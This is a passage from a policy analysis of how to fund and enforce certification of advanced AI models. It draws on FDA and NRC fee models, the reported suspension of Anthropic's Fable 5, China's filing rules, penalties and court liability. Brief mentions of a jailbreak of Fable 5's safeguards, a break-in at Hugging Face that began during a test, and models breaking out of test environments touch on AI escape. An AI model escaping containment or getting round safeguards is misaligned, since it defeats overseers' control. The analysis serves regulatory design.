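Drug companies pay the FDA's application fee whether or not the agency approves the drug. A policy consultant quoted in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* said the money "does not buy yes". Approved products do bring in yearly fees, but the FDA sets its rates by weighing the money it needs against the number of applications it expects, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Over time, one more approved drug should therefore lower the fee for everyone rather than increase the FDA's revenue.

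The companies have more influence over the terms of the whole programme. Congress has to renew it every five years, and industry negotiates the details with the FDA beforehand. Eglovitch's *PDUFA VIII* (2026) reports that in the current talks, industry representatives questioned why payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. They also appear to have changed a proposal for first-in-human drug trials. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reports that a proposed $10 million penalty for running these trials abroad became a $2 million discount for running them in the United States. If Congress doesn't renew the programme by the end of September 2027, the FDA will lose its power to collect the fees, as the industry group BIO (2026) points out.

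With only eight payers, an AI regulator would be even more exposed to this kind of bargaining, so its power to charge fees should be permanent and a published formula should set the rates. The regulator could consult developers about the formula without needing their agreement. The drug law also lets the FDA collect fees only if Congress keeps its own funding above a set level, according to American Action Forum's *Primer Prescription Drug User Fee Agreement*. This discourages Congress from replacing public money with fees, but if Congress did make a deep cut, the FDA would lose its fees as well as the public money.

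### Nuclear charges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges by the hour for work on a particular application or plant, and recovers most of its other costs through yearly fees. Congress sets the NRC's budget, and the NRC then divides the bill among the companies it regulates. Its budget for fiscal year 2026 was $971.5 million, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Public money covered part of this, and the NRC had to recover the remaining $818.8 million. It expected about 23 percent of that amount to come from charges for particular services and 77 percent from yearly fees. Each of the 95 operating power reactors owed $5.554 million for the year, so a company with two reactors paid slightly more in yearly fees than an AI developer would pay in the base case.

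The NRC's hourly rate is $337. To calculate it, the NRC adds $361.3 million for the pay and benefits of staff who do the work, $115.3 million for programme support and $312.3 million for agency overheads, then divides the total by 2.34 million working hours. Programme support and agency overheads therefore make up more than half the rate. The rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because many staff left, so overheads were spread over fewer hours. An AI certifier that relied on hourly charges would have the same problem in a year with few releases, which is another reason to put fixed costs into a yearly charge.

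Applicants with advanced reactor designs pay $154 an hour, because Congress removed overhead from their rate. Public money also covers $10.4 million of relief for small companies and $13.7 million for non-profit educational institutions. A similar discount would help a small AI developer less, because it would not lower the price of computing. If half of the $300 rate were overhead and the regulator removed it, a full certification would still cost $1.6 million.

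For simpler licences, the NRC charges a flat fee based on a five-year average of the hours such work has taken, and reviews those averages every two years. An AI regulator could set its fee per model the same way, though it would need to update the averages at least once a year while testing methods are changing so quickly.

Since October 2026, the NRC has also capped the total it can charge for many applications. It can raise a cap only if the applicant causes substantial delay or extra work that a diligent applicant could have avoided. If a review costs more than the cap for any other reason, neither the applicant nor other companies pay the difference. Some commenters warned that staff would avoid work that might exceed a cap, and that applicants might delay their answers. The NRC disagreed and expects the caps to make reviews more efficient.

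The commenters' worry is more serious for AI because testers may discover halfway through that a model has an unexpected skill, and then need more time even though the developer has done nothing wrong. If the certifier had to pay for the extra work, it would have a reason to stop looking. An AI rule could still cap the developer's fee to make it predictable, but a common fund should pay for any further testing that the regulator approves.

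## Enforcing the duty on uncertified, open and foreign models

A developer can avoid the fee and the tests by ignoring the rule, using its model only in-house, or working from another country. How much of this a law can prevent depends on which activities require a certificate.

### What the duty attaches to

| Act that requires a certificate | What this reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Models that never leave the company | Models trained abroad; dangers that appear only in the finished model |
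| Using it internally | AI agents at work inside the developer | Foreign developers' internal use |
| Releasing it | Domestic developers' public models, including open weights | Harm before release; stolen models |
| Selling it in the country | Foreign and domestic products alike | Free downloads; harm done from abroad |
| Hosting it for others | Foreign and open models on domestic servers | Models on the developer's or user's own machines |

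A duty that began at release would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model. Requiring approval before wide internal use might not have covered it either, because the attack began during a test. A model must be tested before it can be certified, so during testing the law can only require safe conditions, such as an isolated network monitored by people. The certifier would therefore approve the laboratory instead of the model.

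*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would require licences for developers' training runs above 10^25 operations, for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and for companies that build applications on a licensed model. About 100 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second would reach the data centre limit, but at 40 percent of peak speed they would need nearly eight years to perform 10^25 operations. The limit would therefore burden many companies that could never train a covered model, although it would also make it harder to split a training run between small sites.

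Duties on computing companies have had little political success. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were, and developers to be able to shut a model down fully. CSIS finds no shutdown duty in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York. EU legislators never considered obligations for computing providers.

A lighter version might be more likely to succeed. Domestic developers would need a certificate before releasing a covered model anywhere, and anyone else would need one before offering a covered model to people in the country. Cloud companies and app stores would only have to check a public register before carrying a covered model.

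### A domestic developer releases without a certificate

An uncertified model that its developer can still withdraw is the easiest case. The regulator can order the developer to withdraw it and, if the developer refuses, order cloud companies and app stores to stop offering it. The developer should also have to keep the model and its logs, because a certifier will need them to find out what people did with it. If the developer honestly believed the model was below the threshold, the regulator could send it to the short screen and leave it in service for those few days, unless there were signs of danger.

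An order to withdraw an uncertified model can't recall the answers the model has already given, and rivals may have collected enough of them to distil a copy. The developer also keeps the customers it won by releasing early. If it published the weights, withdrawing its own service achieves very little, because others can still run the model.

### A certified model proves dangerous

The closest precedent is Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been tested but not certified. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that on 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the White House called Anthropic and demanded that it disable Fable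 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, within about 90 minutes.

The formal order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

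Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique had found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the Commerce Secretary's letter instead cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that the government left OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 alone and never explained what had made Fable safe again.

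The regulator could judge a new jailbreak by how much it raises the risk estimated in a model's certificate. Take the hypothetical flagship model from earlier, certified for vetted customers only, with a risk of half the legal limit. If a new jailbreak lets all ten of the determined attackers expected among those customers succeed each year, the risk rises to ten times the limit. The regulator should then suspend the model until the developer repairs it. A jailbreak that only exposes information available from other models would hardly change the estimate, so a warning and a deadline for repair would be enough.

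The certificate should also include a recall plan. A developer that has checked its customers' identities can cut off the risky ones and leave hospitals and security teams connected. Without those checks, it may have to cut off everyone to comply with an order aimed at some users, which in Fable's case meant hundreds of millions of people. Even a good plan would not have settled the government's worry about foreign spies, because that worry is more about who uses a model than whether its safeguards work. Certified developers would therefore probably remain exposed to export controls.

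### Open weights published abroad and copied

When a foreign developer publishes a model's weights, a regulator in another country usually has no power over that developer. The regulator can order domestic websites to remove the files, tell cloud companies not to run them, and stop domestic businesses from building products on them. But it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded, including any held by people planning an attack.

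The regulator can at least test such a model without anyone's permission. A full certification would cost $2.2 million in the base case, and the common fund would have to pay because there would be no developer to bill. If a domestic company wanted to sell a service based on the model, it could apply for the certificate itself and pay the fee.

Removing every uncertified open model would also take away useful tools. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse the July break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Removal orders should therefore cover only models that fail the hazard tests.

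Only the developer's own government can require a certificate before the weights are public. China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, proposed export controls on 16 October 2026 that would give it some of this power. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold by then, and that the largest had used about a fifth of it, but that four had passed the parameter threshold.

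China's Commerce Ministry says it wants to keep AI "under human control", but the proposed export licensing is not a safety test. Weights that are already public would be exempt, and new open releases would get automatic licences. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects the process to be mostly monitoring, but notes that it would let Beijing delay or block a release. For now, companies only have to register such exports in advance, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the scope of that duty as unsettled.

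### A foreign developer offers access over the internet

A foreign company that keeps its weights private and sells access online is easier to control, because it can cut off a country's users. The regulator can order it to do so and seize any local assets if it refuses. The regulator can also act through local companies. Z.ai, for example, sells through American cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, and an American regulator could order those providers to stop. It could also order payment companies and app stores to stop serving Z.ai, and network operators to block its site.

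These measures work much better against ordinary customers than against attackers. A bank won't buy a service it can reach only through a disguised connection, but a terrorist might. Someone in a third country can also use the model to attack victims in the country that banned it. Blocking therefore puts commercial pressure on the developer to get a certificate, but does little to contain a model that is already dangerous.

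### What China requires before release

China is a practical example of such pressure. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. Regulators apply this broadly, and even the voice assistant in Mercedes-Benz cars has gone through the process. A company that builds, fine-tunes or runs its own model files it with the national regulator, while one that only calls a model already on file completes a simpler local registration. By the end of October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

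China's filing duty applies to services offered to the public in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign companies, explains that the duty doesn't cover a tool used only by a company's own employees, while lawyers disagree about whether it covers sales to other businesses. A Chinese developer could therefore use a dangerous model internally without filing it. The rules also cover services run from abroad, which the regulator can have blocked. In practice, foreign companies file through a Chinese subsidiary, and most build on a Chinese model.

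The tests mostly concern what a service tells its users. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance vendor, lists at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, along with 500 requests the model should refuse and 500 it should answer. Providers must also respect "core socialist values". This would reveal little about whether a model could break out of a test environment. China has begun to address such dangers separately. It is drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, and *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the state is also building a safety benchmark for models.

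Enforcement relies heavily on intermediaries. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, app stores must check that a service complies before listing it, and regulators can take down unfiled services. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that 15 large platforms in Shanghai searched for unfiled and otherwise illegal AI products, and that the city's platforms had removed more than 2,700 AI agents by June 2025. A democracy could copy the register and the app store checks without the censorship.

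### Comparing the penalties

| Penalty | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily fine | Late reports, refused access and other breaches that continue | A rich developer can treat it as a price |
| Suspension | A dangerous or uncertified model on the developer's servers | Innocent customers suffer, so regulators hesitate |
| Exclusion from public purchasing | Companies that depend on government contracts | Little effect on anyone else |
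| Loss of legal protection | Developers with assets that victims could claim | Works only after harm, and not on losses beyond the developer's worth |

The hypothetical flagship model earns $300 million a month, or $10 million a day. A fine of $1 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum, would take a tenth of that. To deter a developer that cares only about money, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the gain from breaking the rule. Releasing a month early gains $300 million. If the regulator catches nine in ten such releases, the penalty must exceed about $333 million. If it catches only one in five secret major updates worth the same amount, the penalty for those must exceed $1.5 billion. The law could set the fine as a multiple of what the model earned while uncertified, with a higher multiple for concealment.

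Suspension is the best main penalty for releasing a model without a certificate, because it stops the developer from gaining any further from the release, however large the gain. Regulators will use it more readily if they can impose it in steps, for example by stopping new sign-ups before cutting off existing customers.

Exclusion from public purchasing is a much weaker penalty than a full suspension. If government contracts bring in 5 percent of a developer's income, losing them costs one-twentieth as much. But exclusion needs no court case, it also works on foreign suppliers, and a government has good reason not to buy uncertified models anyway. It should follow automatically from the lack of a certificate, so that officials can't use it against companies they dislike.

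### What a certificate should do in court

American courts often treat a breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, so a developer without a required certificate would risk being found negligent if its model hurt someone. The legislature can decide how a valid certificate affects a negligence claim. It could tell courts to ignore the certificate, treat it as evidence of care, presume that the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise, or dismiss the claim.

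Suppose a developer could spend $8 million on a precaution that its certifier did not require. The precaution would cut the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point, so it would be worth $20 million to society. The figures in the table's second column are invented, and the third column multiplies each of them by $20 million.

| Effect of the certificate | Chance that the developer has to pay | Expected saving from the precaution | Does the developer buy it? |
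|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $12 million | Yes |
| Evidence of care | 45% | $9 million | Yes |
| Presumption of care | 20% | $4 million | No |
| Shield | 0% | $0 | No |

The more legal protection a certificate gives, the less reason a developer has to do more than its certifier asks. If every certificate gives the same protection in court, developers also have reason to choose the one that is easiest to get. If a certificate is only evidence, a judge can give more weight to three months of tests with full access than to three weeks without it, so developers have some reason to prefer a strict certifier.

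The usual argument for a shield or a presumption is that developers need a reward for volunteering. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a briefing on the Minnesota House's website, suggests legal protection as a possible incentive in a voluntary scheme, and the Connecticut and California schemes are based on the same idea. The argument no longer applies when certification is compulsory. Developers can still say that they deserve some certainty after meeting every requirement, but bystanders never agreed to bear risks the certifier missed.

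Treating certification as evidence of care is probably the best choice. It should count only for the hazards the certifier tested, and a developer that misleads the certifier should lose this protection.

### Whether development would move abroad

Opponents of national certification argue that developers will move to countries without it, or stay and lose customers to uncertified foreign rivals. The fee, about $10 million a year in the base case, would hardly justify moving a company. Delay is a stronger reason to move, since each week costs the flagship's developer about $70 million.

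If the duty also attaches to sale, a developer can't avoid it by moving its laboratory, because it and its rivals still need certificates to sell to its old customers. China's experience suggests that companies will accept demanding rules to reach a large market. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reports that Apple has trained a language model specifically for China with help from Alibaba and registered its AI service there. But China's rules have also kept out most foreign models, which is equally good evidence that a safety requirement can serve as a trade barrier.

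Requiring certification for access to the home market doesn't protect developers' sales in third countries. An American developer that needed a certificate before releasing a model anywhere would compete in Brazil or India with Chinese companies that needed none. China's filing rules cover only services offered in China, and its proposed export controls would exempt access through apps and websites. A legislature could let developers sell uncertified models abroad, but people there could use them to create pathogens or launch cyberattacks that cross borders. The legislature may therefore have to accept some lost sales, though there would be fewer if certification were quick and foreign customers valued the certificate.

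Small countries have the opposite problem. A developer that makes $5 million a year in profit from a country will leave rather than pay twice that for separate national certificates.

### Recognising each other's certificates

If countries recognised each other's certificates, that would solve much of this. A developer could sell in several countries with one certificate and would have less to gain by moving abroad, and a small country could rely on tests it could never afford itself. But developers might apply in whichever country was most lenient, so each government should be able to see the full report, retest a sample of models and stop recognising a country whose certificates prove unreliable.

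Recognition could also be partial. CSIS notes that EU rules cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which American bills leave out. The EU could accept an American certificate's findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks and require extra tests for the other risks its rules cover.

Governments are still a long way from this. A network of national AI testing institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU but not China. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests of AI agents, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*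 (2025).

The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains how to choose existing tests, get a model's best performance and grade its answers automatically. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harm, or how to interpret results. These tasks make up most of a certifier's work. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says agents will get particular attention next, but describes no plan for members to accept each other's findings.

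Two or three governments could go further on their own by having their institutes test the same flagship model separately and compare results. If the institutes disagreed about whether it should pass, the governments would learn whether this was because of the tests or because they accept different levels of risk. Better shared methods could fix the tests, but the governments would have to reach a political agreement on acceptable risk.
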